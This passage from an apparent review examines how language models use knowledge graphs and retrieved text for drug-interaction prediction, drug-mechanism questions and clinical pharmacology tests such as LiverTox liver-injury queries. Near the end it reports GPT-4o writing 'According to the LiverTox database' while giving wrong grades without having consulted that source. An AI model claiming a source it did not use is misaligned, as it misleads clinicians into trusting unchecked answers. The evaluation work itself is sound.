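| Group | Nothing masked | Drug names masked | Graph items masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
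| PK, mediator recorded | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.798 | 0.808 |
| PD, mediator recorded | 0.936 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.882 |
| PK, no mediator recorded | 0.602 | 0.557 | 0.606 | 0.553 |
| PD, no mediator recorded | 0.759 | 0.725 | 0.743 | 0.684 |
| All pairs | 0.776 | 0.759 | 0.739 | 0.708 |

For PK interactions with a mediator, hiding the graph items lowered performance by 0.08, while hiding the drug names did not lower it. Where no mediator was on record, hiding the names lowered performance more. This is good evidence that the model uses the graph, and relies on names when the graph contains no shared enzyme. The result for PD interactions with a mediator is less certain because the drop of 0.029 varied a lot between runs.

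More surprisingly, the model still reached an AUC of 0.708 when both drug names and graph items were hidden (last column), so it kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

One possible explanation is that the prompt still shows how much information DrugBank has about each drug. A drug with several recorded enzymes and transporters has probably been studied more, and so has more recorded interactions. A model can use that pattern without identifying the drugs or enzymes involved. The pattern may help predict which pairs DrugBank lists, but it would be a poor reason to tell a patient that two medicines are dangerous together.

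The paper describes the mask inconsistently, in one place as covering only the shared items and in another as covering all items from the graph. The mask must cover more than the valid mediators, because it also changed the predicted probability by about 0.11 on average for interactions that have no valid mediators. If some graph items stayed visible, they could account for part of the 0.708.

Liang and colleagues also gave the model every item on record instead of at most three of each kind. Overall AUC rose by less than 0.01, and masking had much the same effects. The three-item limit therefore left out little that the model could use.

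### Swapping one drug for another

Masking text works only for methods that read text. To compare all nine methods, Liang and colleagues replaced one drug in an interacting pair with another unseen drug, so that the new pair had no recorded interaction. They measured how much the predicted probability changed. A method whose prediction fell from 0.9 to 0.3 would score 0.6.

The next table gives the average change for six of the methods. DSN-DDI sees only molecular structures.

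| Method | Mediator recorded | No mediator recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmerGNN | 0.489 | 0.319 | 0.170 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 1B | 0.435 | 0.291 | 0.145 |
| TextDDI | 0.353 | 0.310 | 0.042 |
| DSN-DDI | 0.436 | 0.400 | 0.035 |
| TIGER | 0.225 | 0.217 | 0.008 |
| MKG-FENN | 0.069 | 0.076 | −0.007 |

MKG-FENN's output barely changed when a different drug was substituted, as expected of a method that almost always answers "yes". TIGER's output changed moderately, but no more when a mediator linked the original pair. The outputs of EmerGNN and the fine-tuned model changed much more when there was a mediator than when there was none. Liang and colleagues conclude that only these two use mediators, and that access to a graph does not guarantee its use.

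The swap test is weaker evidence than masking. Swapping a drug also changes the name, structure and set of targets, so the test cannot isolate the enzyme's effect. DSN-DDI receives no enzyme information, yet its output changed about as much as the language model's when a mediator was on record. The difference between the two groups also depends on accuracy, because a method that is right more often on interactions with a mediator will tend to change its answer more when the correct answer changes, whatever information it uses.

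Another result in the paper suggests that TIGER and MKG-FENN do use their graphs. When Liang and colleagues switched off each method's entire graph input, the predicted probability moved by about 0.2 for TIGER and 0.3 for MKG-FENN. Masking the graph items moved the language model's predicted probability by only 0.13, though the sizes are not strictly comparable because switching off an internal signal is a cruder change than masking words. The abstract's statement that several graph methods "change little" when the mediator is masked goes too far, because the tests do not mask the mediator alone for these methods. They show that TIGER and MKG-FENN respond to the graph about equally whether or not it contains a mediator.

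### Blocking attention to the graph words

The third test changes the model's internal processing and leaves the prompt alone. Language models like Llama use a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each word draws on earlier words. Liang and colleagues blocked the position that produces the answer from attending to the graph items in every layer. In a separate run, they blocked attention to the drug names. They did this for the 1B Llama and a 0.5B Qwen model. The table gives the change in AUC.

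| Group | Llama: graph items blocked | Llama: names blocked | Qwen: graph items blocked | Qwen: names blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PK, mediator recorded | −0.208 | +0.016 | −0.210 | +0.030 |
| PD, mediator recorded | −0.191 | +0.001 | −0.222 | −0.006 |
| PK, no mediator recorded | −0.017 | −0.047 | −0.038 | −0.071 |
| PD, no mediator recorded | −0.074 | −0.034 | −0.095 | −0.041 |

The results agree with those of the masking test, and the losses are larger. They also hold for two models from different companies, so they are less likely to reflect a quirk of one model.

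Part of the contrast arises because the groups started at different AUCs. PK interactions without a mediator started at only 0.60, so their AUC could not fall much before reaching chance. PD interactions without a mediator are a fairer comparison because they started at 0.76 and had plenty of room to fall. Their AUC still fell much less than in the groups with a mediator.

Blocking attention is an imprecise test. Information about an enzyme can still reach the answer through other words, and the model shifts the blocked attention elsewhere, which may disrupt its processing in ways unrelated to enzymes. The block also covers all graph items, so it does not show that the model compares the two lists and finds the match.

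The dependence on the graph is spread widely through the model. Llama divides its attention among 512 units called heads, and blocking the three that focus most on graph items lowered the score by only 0.02 on PK interactions with a mediator. Liang and colleagues also tried seven ways of adjusting the fine-tuned model's attention to improve its answers, and the best raised AUC by 0.001. They infer that the model lacks knowledge about the harder pairs, and that redirecting its attention can't supply it.

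A simple further test would replace the shared enzyme in only one drug's list, for example by swapping CYP3A4 for a different real enzyme. A model that relies on a match between the lists should become less confident, while a model that treats any mention of CYP3A4 as a warning should change less. The masks in ColdDDI can't distinguish these cases because they cover both drugs at once.

Rare mediators would be another way to tell them apart, but the data contain few. Of 2,273 test interactions with a mediator, 2,137 involve one that more than 1,000 training pairs share. The model found 89% of these. It found 21 of the 28 interactions involving a mediator that 200 or fewer training pairs share, but 28 is too few for a firm conclusion.

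### Without fine-tuning, most of the models guess

Liang and colleagues also tested 11 open-weight models (which anyone can download) without fine-tuning. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each received five kinds of prompt: drug names only, labelled pairs of drugs with similar structures, graph facts as database entries, the same facts as sentences, and labelled pairs of drugs that share proteins with the drugs in the question.

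None of the prompts worked. AUC averaged 0.51 over the 55 combinations and never exceeded 0.584. Most models gave nearly the same answer to every question. All three Gemma models almost always answered "no", and most Qwen models almost always answered "yes". AUC ranged from 0.459 to 0.548 when the graph facts were written as sentences, the format that worked best after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning with that format raised AUC to between 0.73 and 0.80. Larger models did not do consistently better. The 12B Gemma had the highest AUC, 0.798, but the 1B Llama reached 0.776 with higher recall.

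With graph facts in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-4o reached an AUC of 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75, both much better than guessing. The fine-tuned 1B model scored 0.80 on the same test pairs. Claude beat six of the seven conventional methods with a published score on those pairs, all of which had trained on tens of thousands of labelled interactions. Liang and colleagues nevertheless present the commercial models' results as a failure of prompting.

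The two models would behave very differently as interaction checkers. At a cut-off of 0.5, Claude found only 27% of the interactions, but 89% of the pairs it flagged were recorded interactions. GPT-4o found 67%, and 66% of the pairs it flagged were recorded interactions. With a lower cut-off, Claude would find more interactions but also raise more false alarms.

These scores do not show whether the graph facts helped, because Liang and colleagues tested both models only with the facts in the prompt. The models may have already learned many of the interactions in training. The open-weight models also had to answer "yes" or "no", with the score based on the probability of each word, whereas the commercial models had to state a probability, which may be an easier way to express doubt.

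### Clinical descriptions in place of graph facts

To compare text with graph facts, GPT-4o wrote a clinical description of each drug covering its class, uses, general mechanism, dosing and side effects. Liang and colleagues had it leave out the names of specific enzymes, targets and interacting drugs, and masked any that slipped through. They then fine-tuned the 1B model with different combinations of evidence:

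| Evidence in the prompt | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Drug names | 0.685 | 51% |
| Names and descriptions | 0.734 | 68% |
| Names and graph facts | 0.776 | 70% |
| Names, graph facts and descriptions | 0.790 | 69% |

Recall was about the same with descriptions as with graph facts. Adding descriptions to the graph facts raised AUC by 0.014, less than the typical variation between runs.

The models with descriptions also had only one pass through the training data, at a lower learning rate, while the models without them had four passes. More training might have improved the results of the models with descriptions, or it might have led to overfitting.

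This conflicts less than it seems to with the fine-tuned K-Paths results, in which definitions did about as well as paths, because the definitions Abdullahi and colleagues used could name enzymes, as ritonavir's does, whereas the descriptions in ColdDDI could not. The important factor may be whether the prompt names the relevant enzyme, and the format may matter less once a model has trained on it.

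### Drug synonyms and memorized interactions

A model that only memorized facts about drug names might change its answer if the same drug goes by another name, such as acetaminophen for paracetamol. Liang and colleagues tested this on 556 drug pairs by replacing both names with synonyms from DrugBank and leaving any graph facts unchanged. They compared a model fine-tuned on names alone with one fine-tuned on names and graph facts.

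| | Names only | Names and graph facts |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer after the change | 73% | 85% |
| Average change in probability | 0.229 | 0.125 |
| AUC with usual names | 0.692 | 0.771 |
| AUC with synonyms | 0.638 | 0.753 |

Graph facts made the answers more consistent across different names for the same drug, presumably because the facts identify the drug's properties. But 15% of the answers still changed when only the name was different. A hospital using such a model would first need to convert every drug name to a standard one.

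The synonym test also gives some evidence against memorization as the main source of the model's success. Liang and colleagues add evidence from approval dates, finding that recall rose from 69% for pairs whose older drug was approved before 2000 to 97% for pairs whose older drug was approved in 2020 or later. If the model were relying on interactions memorized in its original training, it should do better on older drugs, which have had more time to appear in print.

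The trend is limited evidence because the newest group averaged only 20 interactions per run. AUC also did not rise steadily across the groups, so part of the increase in recall may come from answering "yes" more often. Liang and colleagues suggest that newer drugs have more complete entries in DrugBank. If so, better evidence in the prompts for newer drugs could hide an advantage from memorized facts about older ones.

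### Why K-Paths could help models that had no training

K-Paths raised the macro F1 of an untrained 8B Llama by 13 points on severity, whereas the untrained models in ColdDDI still performed close to chance when given graph facts. Both results can be true because the experiments differ in several ways.

The tasks differ because the two drugs always interact in K-Paths, whereas in ColdDDI the model must decide whether they do. A shared side effect might help a model tell a moderate interaction from a major one but not help it decide whether two drugs interact. Success at one task does not carry over to the other. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model to choose among 215 interaction types, it was right for 34% of pairs with two unseen drugs, and its macro F1 was only 3.6 out of 100.

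The prompts also differ in how much the model must work out. A K-Paths sentence already states how the two drugs are connected. In ColdDDI, the model must compare two lists and answer in one word, with no room to write out its reasoning. Fine-tuning can teach a model to make that comparison, but a small model that hasn't been fine-tuned may not be able to.

K-Paths can also supply known interactions of other drugs and links between similar drugs, while the graph-fact prompts in ColdDDI contain neither. Known interactions are not enough by themselves, however, since the two ColdDDI prompts with labelled pairs also failed. Those pairs could not include either drug in the question, and the same restriction made labelled pairs less effective in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

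Finally, Abdullahi and colleagues used Llama models that Meta had trained to follow instructions, whereas ColdDDI's published example command names the base version of Llama 3.2, which has not had that training. If the untrained tests used base models throughout, the constant "yes" or "no" answers may be partly due to the models' failure to follow the prompt, and would be weak evidence of whether the facts were useful.

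Running the K-Paths prompts on ColdDDI's questions, especially with the known interactions removed, would distinguish between some of these explanations. Masking the enzyme in the K-Paths prompts would also do this.

### Gaps in DrugBank affect both sides of the comparison

Some of the unrecorded pairs that ColdDDI counts as "no" may be real interactions. To estimate how many, Liang and colleagues compared three older versions of DrugBank and found that between 0.5% and 4% of unrecorded pairs were listed as interactions in a later version. The true error rate is probably higher, because the comparison counts only interactions that curators had added by version 5.1.4. ColdDDI uses version 5.1.13, and the comparison does not cover interactions added after that version.

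A mediator may also be missing because the database is incomplete. Liang and colleagues added enzymes, transporters and targets from three other databases, PharmGKB, ChEMBL and KEGG. Under a looser rule that ignored the drugs' roles, 38,590 interactions gained a mediator, most of them because of KEGG. The difference in the model's recall between interactions with and without a mediator fell only from 43 to 40 points.

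That makes the main result fairly robust to how the interactions are labeled, but the model's predictions still came from the original prompts, which didn't include the added facts. A more useful experiment would add the missing enzymes and targets to the prompt and count how many of the missed interactions the model then finds. This may not help with pairs like aspirin and warfarin, which share an outcome but not a protein. K-Paths can retrieve shared side effects, so it might find a link for such pairs, but shared side effects also link many drugs that are safe together.

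## Graph retrieval for questions about how a drug acts on a disease

Most of the experiments so far concern pairs of drugs, but researchers also use knowledge graphs to help a model explain how a drug treats a disease, for example by naming the gene it acts on. Joy and Su tested this with their system BTE-RAG in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks* (2026). GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, named the expected gene for 51% of the questions without retrieved facts in the prompt and 76% with them. The facts helped less when the answer was a metabolite (a small molecule in the body's chemistry) and hardly at all when it was a drug. The graph and the answer key share several sources, so the test partly measures how well the system looks up known answers.

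BTE-RAG reuses parts of an earlier system that Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024) described in *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*. That system added facts to a model's prompt from SPOKE, a very large biomedical knowledge graph that Morris, Soman and colleagues (2023) described in *The scalable precision medicine open knowledge engine (SPOKE)*. It centred on diseases, and Joy and Su wanted to cover more kinds of question. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (2026) lists several similar systems from other groups, including MedGraphRAG, which also connects medical terms to papers and dictionary definitions. According to the survey, graphs are costly to curate and may lag behind clinical knowledge.

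### From a question to a prompt

BioThings Explorer, the "BTE" in BTE-RAG, queries the original databases live instead of storing their data in a single graph, as Hetionet does. As Callaghan, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe in *BioThings Explorer*, the program first looks up which databases hold the kind of link it needs, such as links between drugs and genes. It queries those databases and translates between their codes, because two databases may use different codes for the same gene. It then combines the results into one small graph.

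New facts become available as soon as a database adds them, but the same query may return different facts a month later. Joy and Su, who had access to 61 databases, therefore saved and published the results they used.

BTE-RAG turns a question into a prompt in five steps:

1. It identifies the drug, disease or biological process in the question.
2. It queries BioThings Explorer separately for each one. For a gene question, one query finds genes linked to the drug and another finds genes linked to the disease.
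3. It writes each link as a sentence, such as "drug X inhibits gene Y".
4. It can filter out the sentences least related to the question.
5. It gives the model the remaining sentences and the question, and the model replies with a name and no explanation.

In the main tests, the questions came with the correct database code for each name, so step 1 was already done. In a separate check, GPT-3.5 found all the necessary names in 89% to 99% of questions, depending on the question set. Joy and Su did not test questions from real users, which might contain brand names or misspellings.

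Lovastatin and high cholesterol can serve as an illustration, though this is not an example from the paper. Without retrieval, the model sees only the question of which gene matters most in how lovastatin treats high cholesterol. It has to recall HMGCR, the gene for the enzyme that lovastatin blocks. With retrieval, the prompt might also contain these facts:

- Lovastatin inhibits HMGCR.
- CYP3A4 breaks down lovastatin.
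- High cholesterol is associated with LDLR.
- High cholesterol is associated with PCSK9.

The model now only has to choose the right gene from a short list. It could still wrongly choose CYP3A4, which affects how long lovastatin stays in the body but is not how the drug lowers cholesterol. The verb "inhibits" is a useful clue here, unlike "binds" in a K-Paths sentence. K-Paths hides direct links that could reveal the answer, but BTE-RAG keeps the link between lovastatin and HMGCR because the query is meant to find it.

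### Three question sets from DrugMechDB

The questions come from DrugMechDB, a collection of drug mechanisms (Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues, 2023). Curators read descriptions of how drugs work and wrote each mechanism as a path from the drug to the disease, through proteins, biological processes and other steps. The collection has 5,666 paths for 4,583 pairs of a drug and a disease it treats.

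Joy and Su selected paths with exactly one item of the relevant kind and turned them into questions:

| Answer | Information in the question | Path must contain exactly one | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | Drug and disease | Gene | 798 |
| Metabolite | Drug and disease | Metabolite | 201 |
| Drug | Disease and biological process | Biological process | 842 |

This selection leaves out drugs that work through several genes at once. In a published review of the paper for the journal *GigaScience*, Sajib Acharjee Dip objected that real mechanisms often have several parts and that allowing only one correct answer makes the task artificial. Joy and Su acknowledge this limitation.

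The problem is probably worst for the drug questions. Lovastatin and simvastatin both treat high cholesterol by reducing the amount the body makes. If the answer key has lovastatin, the answer "simvastatin" does not match it, although it is correct. Joy and Su count unique pairs of question and answer, so the same question could appear twice with different answers.

### Large gains on genes, small gains on drugs

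Joy and Su tested mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o. They set both models to give the most likely answer each time. For the gene questions, they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected gene symbol.

| Model | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 407 (51.0%) | 605 (75.8%) | 245 | 47 |
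| GPT-4o | 557 (69.8%) | 627 (78.6%) | 119 | 49 |

Retrieval narrowed the gap between the models from 19 points to 3. The larger model gained less, as in two of the three K-Paths tests, so models from 2026 may gain even less.

Both conditions use the same questions, so the relevant statistic is McNemar's test, which considers only the answers that changed between right and wrong:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

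Here b is the number of wrong answers that retrieval corrected, and c is the number of correct answers it made wrong. The result is about 134 for GPT-4o mini and 29 for GPT-4o. A value above 3.84 would be unlikely to arise by chance (p below 0.05). The test assumes that the questions are independent. They are not if several drugs in the set act on the same gene, but the gains are too large for this to matter much.

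GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose by 24.8 percentage points, or 49% of its starting value, but the paper's discussion gives the improvement as over 60%. The higher figure may come from the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrected (245 of 391, or 63%).

Joy and Su also tested GeneGPT, an earlier system in which the model itself queries US government databases. It scored between 37% and 45% on the gene questions, below the same models with no retrieval, which shows that access to databases can make answers worse. GeneGPT is probably a weak comparison for this task, though, because it was designed for questions about genes rather than drugs.

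Metabolites and drugs often have several names, so Joy and Su scored those answers by similarity. A program turns the model's answer and the expected answer into lists of numbers, *a* and *e*, and calculates

similarity = (*a* · *e*) / (|*a*| × |*e*|)

Identical names score 1. The next table gives the share of answers that scored at least 0.90.

| Answer | Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
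|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolite | GPT-4o mini | 13.9% | 25.4% |
| Metabolite | GPT-4o | 14.9% | 26.4% |
| Drug | GPT-4o mini | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Drug | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 17.1% |

The abstract reports the metabolite gains as increases of 82% and 77%, but these are relative to a low baseline, and about three quarters of the answers still scored below 0.90 with retrieval. On the 842 drug questions, GPT-4o gave 129 high-scoring answers without retrieval and 144 with it. Joy and Su compared the similarity scores question by question and found no systematic benefit from retrieval on this set.

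It is also unclear how well similarity measures correctness. Different drugs can have similar names, and the same substance can have several names that look nothing alike. Tabone asked for experts to check 50 to 100 answers without knowing which condition produced them. Joy and Su added results for cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.95, which show much the same pattern, but they do not report an expert check.

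BTE-RAG's drug results are probably poor partly because it looks only for direct links. Lovastatin links directly to HMGCR, so one query can find that connection. But a drug usually affects a biological process through a protein, which puts the drug two hops from the process. A query for drugs linked directly to the process may therefore miss the right one. BioThings Explorer can follow longer chains, so this explanation would be easy to test.

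### Filtering out weakly related facts

A query can return many irrelevant facts, so Joy and Su also tried removing the sentences least similar to the question. The effect depended on the question set:

| Answer | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|
| Gene | Removing the lowest 10% of sentences left accuracy the same or slightly higher |
| Metabolite | The benefit of retrieval survived even with 90% of sentences removed |
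| Drug | Removing 10–20% reduced the benefit, and removing more than 40% essentially erased it |

The metabolite scores in the earlier table come from a filter that kept only the top fifth of sentences. If Joy and Su chose that setting after seeing the results, the gain may be slightly overstated. But at every setting, each model had at least 40 high-scoring answers, compared with 28 and 30 without retrieval.

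Joy and Su suggest that the drug questions depend on evidence spread over many facts. The filter may also work poorly for these questions. A gene or metabolite question names the drug, so sentences about that drug rank high, and one of them may contain the answer. A drug question names only the disease and the process, so every sentence of the form "drug X treats this disease" looks about equally relevant, and the filter may discard the right drug almost at random.

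### Answers that retrieval made worse

Retrieval led GPT-4o mini to give wrong answers to about one in nine of the gene questions it had answered correctly on its own, and GPT-4o to about one in eleven. In the main text of an earlier version of the paper, Joy and Su (2025) gave only the number of answers that retrieval corrected. They added the number it made wrong after Tabone asked for an analysis of these cases.

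On 168 gene questions, GPT-4o was right either with retrieval or without it, but not both. The answer with retrieval was right on 71% of these questions. On the other 29%, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and a user who sees only the answer with retrieval can't tell when this has happened.

Joy and Su examined the cases across all three question sets in which retrieval hurt GPT-4o mini's performance. In most of them, either the right item was in the prompt but buried among many less specific ones, or the databases lacked the necessary link. In a few cases, the filter had removed the relevant fact.

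Another type of error involved different forms of the same drug. In one case, the expected answer was chloramphenicol, an antibiotic. GPT-4o mini did better without retrieval. With retrieval, it answered chloramphenicol palmitate, an oral form that the body converts into chloramphenicol. A pharmacist might accept either name, so the scoring may account for some of the measured harm from retrieval.

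### How much of the test is lookup

DrugMechDB and BioThings Explorer share many sources. The table combines the account by Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues with two lists of the databases that BioThings Explorer can reach, from NCATS Translator's *Service Provider* page and the Monarch Initiative's *infores catalog*. MolePro, MyChem and MyGene are services that pass on data from other databases.

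| Source | Use in DrugMechDB | Route into BioThings Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| DrugBank | Main descriptions of mechanisms | MolePro |
| Inxight Drugs | Main descriptions of mechanisms | MolePro |
| DrugCentral | List of drugs and the diseases they treat | MyChem and MolePro |
| Reactome | Supporting information | MyGene and MolePro |
| UniProt | Supporting information | MolePro |
| Gene Ontology | Supporting information | Its own services |

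The lists may not match the exact set of databases in the experiment, but Joy and Su also name DrugBank as a source. DrugMechDB is not on the NCATS list, and the Monarch catalogue shows no service that uses it, so the model probably did not receive the answer key itself. But if a curator read in DrugBank that lovastatin blocks the HMGCR enzyme and entered this in DrugMechDB, BioThings Explorer could retrieve the same fact from the same entry.

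Researchers have found only part of DrugMechDB in two other graphs. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues found that MechRepoNet, a graph that combines 18 data sources, contained 29% of DrugMechDB's links overall and 61% of its links between drugs and proteins. *KGML-xDTD* searched another large graph for three-hop paths that matched DrugMechDB's mechanisms and found one for only 472 of 3,327 drug–disease pairs, partly because names did not match across the two databases.

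Complete mechanisms therefore seem to be rare in these graphs, while the link from a drug to its protein is often present. Answering a gene question requires only that link. According to DrugMechDB's project page, people usually describe a drug's mechanism simply by its protein target, although more steps lie between the target and the disease. BTE-RAG did best on the questions closest to looking up a target.

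Lookup is useful to a researcher who wants to know a drug's target, and choosing the right gene from a long list takes some skill. But a high score is weak evidence that the model can work out a mechanism that nobody has recorded. Joy and Su could address this by reporting how often the expected gene was in the prompt, and how accurate the models were when it was not. They could also remove all facts from DrugBank and the other shared sources and rerun the test. Tabone suggested this kind of test and one on outside data.

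For outside data, Joy and Su chose questions from GeneTuring, a genomics test, that ask which gene is related to a disease. Retrieval raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 33% to 77% and GPT-4o's from 56% to 80%, and it made very few correct answers wrong. The published counts imply that they used about 100 questions. These gains show that the benefit is not limited to DrugMechDB, but the GeneTuring questions do not involve drugs and are even closer to simple lookup than DrugMechDB's.

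### A mechanism is not a verdict on a treatment

Joy and Su present BTE-RAG as an advance for both research and clinical decision-making, but none of their questions involves a patient. Naming a mechanism is also a different task from judging whether a drug is safe or effective.

Every pair in DrugMechDB is an established use of the drug, so a model answering the gene questions never has to say that a drug does not treat the disease. A graph can easily supply a plausible gene, as the vincristine example showed. If someone asked how an ineffective drug treats a disease, BTE-RAG could still retrieve genes linked to each, and the model might name one without indicating that the premise was false.

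Even a correct mechanism doesn't establish that a treatment works. A drug can block its target in the laboratory but fail to reach the diseased tissue at a safe dose, or the target may matter less to the disease than expected. Doctors learn whether a drug helps patients mainly from clinical trials, which measure outcomes such as survival or heart attacks.

A drug's safety also depends on facts other than its mechanism. HMGCR is the right answer for lovastatin whether or not the patient also takes ketoconazole, which can raise lovastatin to a harmful level. BioThings Explorer can retrieve DDInter's interaction records, but BTE-RAG requests only genes for a gene question, so a warning about ketoconazole would not appear in the prompt.

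## Language models and text retrieval in clinical pharmacology

Pharmacists need to know whether a particular patient can safely take a set of medicines at the prescribed doses, and what to change if not. They rarely need to name the gene that a drug acts on. Researchers test language models on these medication-safety questions with case reports, examinations and real prescriptions. When they add retrieval, they usually retrieve text, such as a drug's package insert, rather than links from a graph.

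Without retrieval, the models recognized most interactions but often raised false alarms and judged severity poorly. Retrieved text improved answers about liver injury. In a Shanghai hospital, junior pharmacists missed 28 of 62 faulty prescriptions when they worked alone and 1 when they used a model with retrieved drug information. This is the strongest result for text retrieval, but none of those prescriptions contained a significant drug interaction, so it doesn't show whether retrieval helps with interactions.

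Most of this evidence is recent. The scoping review by Ong and colleagues covered 30 studies published up to October 2024. None reported using retrieval, and none tested a model prospectively in its intended setting. But clinicians already use such tools widely. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' medical questions, has reported hundreds of millions of consultations, according to Pharmacy Times (2026).

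### Interactions that had already harmed a patient

In *Can large language models detect drug-drug interactions leading to adverse drug reactions?*, Achalme, Babin and colleagues (2025) drew 104 reports at random from France's national database of adverse drug reactions and gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a summary of each case, with no retrieved evidence. Of the 104 cases, 82 involved a drug interaction and 22 did not.

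ChatGPT missed 1 of the 82 interactions, and Claude and Gemini missed about 4 each. False alarms were far more common, occurring in 7 to 14 of the 22 reports without an interaction, depending on the model. The false-alarm rates are rough because so few reports had no interaction, but they make the detection rates much less impressive.

The task was also easier in one respect than checking a new prescription, because the patient had already had a reaction and the model could work backwards from the symptoms. Even so, the models did much worse on the full set of questions about each interaction. Claude answered 68% correctly, ChatGPT 66% and Gemini 33%.

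### Finding an interaction and grading it

In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built 750 test cases, which three board-certified pharmacists reviewed. The reference answers came from Lexidrug, which rates interactions on the same A-to-X scale as Lexi-Interact. The three models, including Google's medical model MedGemma, had no retrieval.

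| Task | GPT-4o mini | MedGemma 27B | Llama 3 70B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a proposed category is right for a drug pair | 61.0% | 50.1% | 59.8% | 50% |
| Choose which of two drugs interacts with a third | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.5% | 50% |
| Find the interacting pair among 4 to 6 drugs | 71.3% | 80.0% | 68.6% | 7–17% |

Llama's score on the second task is doubtful, because the published confidence interval, 93.2% to 98.4%, lies entirely above it.

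In the lists of 4 to 6 drugs, the models missed 20% to 26% of the pairs that should be avoided according to Lexidrug (the paper's discussion gives 24% to 30%). They missed 26% to 42% of the pairs that need only monitoring. One of the missed pairs was enoxaparin and alteplase, which both act against blood clots and together can cause dangerous bleeding. Another was spironolactone and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together can raise potassium to a harmful level.

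Every list in this task contained exactly one interaction, and the model had to name one pair. It could not answer that a list was safe, so the task does not measure false alarms in the usual sense.

The first task does measure a kind of false alarm. For each drug pair, Blotske and colleagues proposed the correct category once and a wrong category once. What they call recall is the share of correct categories that the model accepted, not the share of interactions that it found. Because right and wrong proposals were equally common, the published scores also imply how often it accepted a wrong one:

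wrong categories accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

Llama accepted 62% of the correct categories and about 42% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o mini accepted 47% and 25%. MedGemma was the best of the three at finding the interacting pair in a list, but it accepted 38% of both correct and wrong categories, so it could not distinguish between them. Recognizing an interaction and grading it seem to be separate skills. Some of the errors may come from the grades themselves, since reference databases often disagree about them.

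The answers were also inconsistent. Blotske and colleagues asked each question nine times, at a setting that allows some randomness, and the models were right all nine times on only 31% to 43% of the category questions.

### Case reports and examination questions

In *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ordak, Adamczyk and colleagues gave four chatbots 20 published case reports of drug interactions. For each case, the chatbots had to identify the cause, adjust the treatment, explain the mechanism and cite sources. Specialists among the authors compared the answers with the published reports and scored them from 0 to 10.

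ChatGPT-4o did best, and none of its answers fell into the lowest of three bands. It scored significantly lower on adjusting the treatment than on the other three questions. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Advanced 2.0 were also worse at adjusting the treatment than at identifying the cause. A model that recognizes an interaction may therefore still give poor advice about it.

One of the missed interactions involved an eight-year-old boy with pneumonia and asthma. He took a prednisolone elixir that contained 5% alcohol and received the antibiotic ceftriaxone about two and a half hours later. His face flushed because the ceftriaxone interacted with the alcohol. ChatGPT-3.5 attributed the flushing to a staphylococcal infection and gave an allergy to ceftriaxone as a second possibility. The boy's first doctors had also diagnosed an allergy. A path between prednisolone and ceftriaxone would not have helped,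 because the interaction was with alcohol, an inactive ingredient of that particular elixir.

All 20 reports involved an interaction, so this test cannot measure false alarms. Some of the reports may also have been in the chatbots' training data.

Ordak and colleagues also tested the four chatbots on 240 questions from the Polish specialist examination for hospital pharmacists. Each answered 83% to 86% correctly, with no significant difference between them. Yet Gemini produced 38% of the low-scoring answers about interactions and 63% of those in a separate test on choosing treatments. Examination scores are evidently a poor guide to how a model handles a patient's case.

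### Looking up liver injury in LiverTox

LiverTox is a US government reference on liver injury caused by drugs. Its entries are long, and a clinician may have to read a good deal to find one fact. Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026), in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, built a system that finds the relevant passages and gives them to a language model. It works as follows:

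1. A program divides 1,343 drug entries into 8,759 passages of about 1,500 characters. It labels each passage with its drug and section, such as "Mechanism of Injury" or "Outcome and Management".
2. BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. If the question names a drug, the search covers only that drug's entry.
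4. The program ranks the passages by their similarity to the question, using the same cosine measure as BTE-RAG. It gives extra weight to passages about the right drug and to the sections that matter most for the question.
5. The model receives the five highest-ranked passages and cites the sections it used.

The restriction in step 3 is probably important. Descriptions of liver injury are similar across drugs, so a search by meaning alone could return a convincing passage about the wrong drug.

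Three liver specialists wrote 25 questions and scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced each one. They used LiverTox as the standard.

| Model | Retrieval | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.58 | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 4.40 | 4.10 | 4.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | 4.30 | 3.98 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 3.78 | 3.56 | 3.94 |
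| GPT-4o | No | 3.64 | 3.50 | 3.86 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only LiverTox | No | 3.24 | 3.36 | 3.82 |

Retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost one point. Telling the model to rely on LiverTox without supplying the text did not help. In that condition, GPT-4o wrote "According to the LiverTox database" and then graded the antidepressant duloxetine C for its likelihood of causing liver injury, when the correct grade is B. It also gave the epilepsy drug phenytoin a C, but LiverTox grades it A, which means it is a well-known cause of liver injury. A reader could easily take the mention of LiverTox to mean that the model had looked up the answer.

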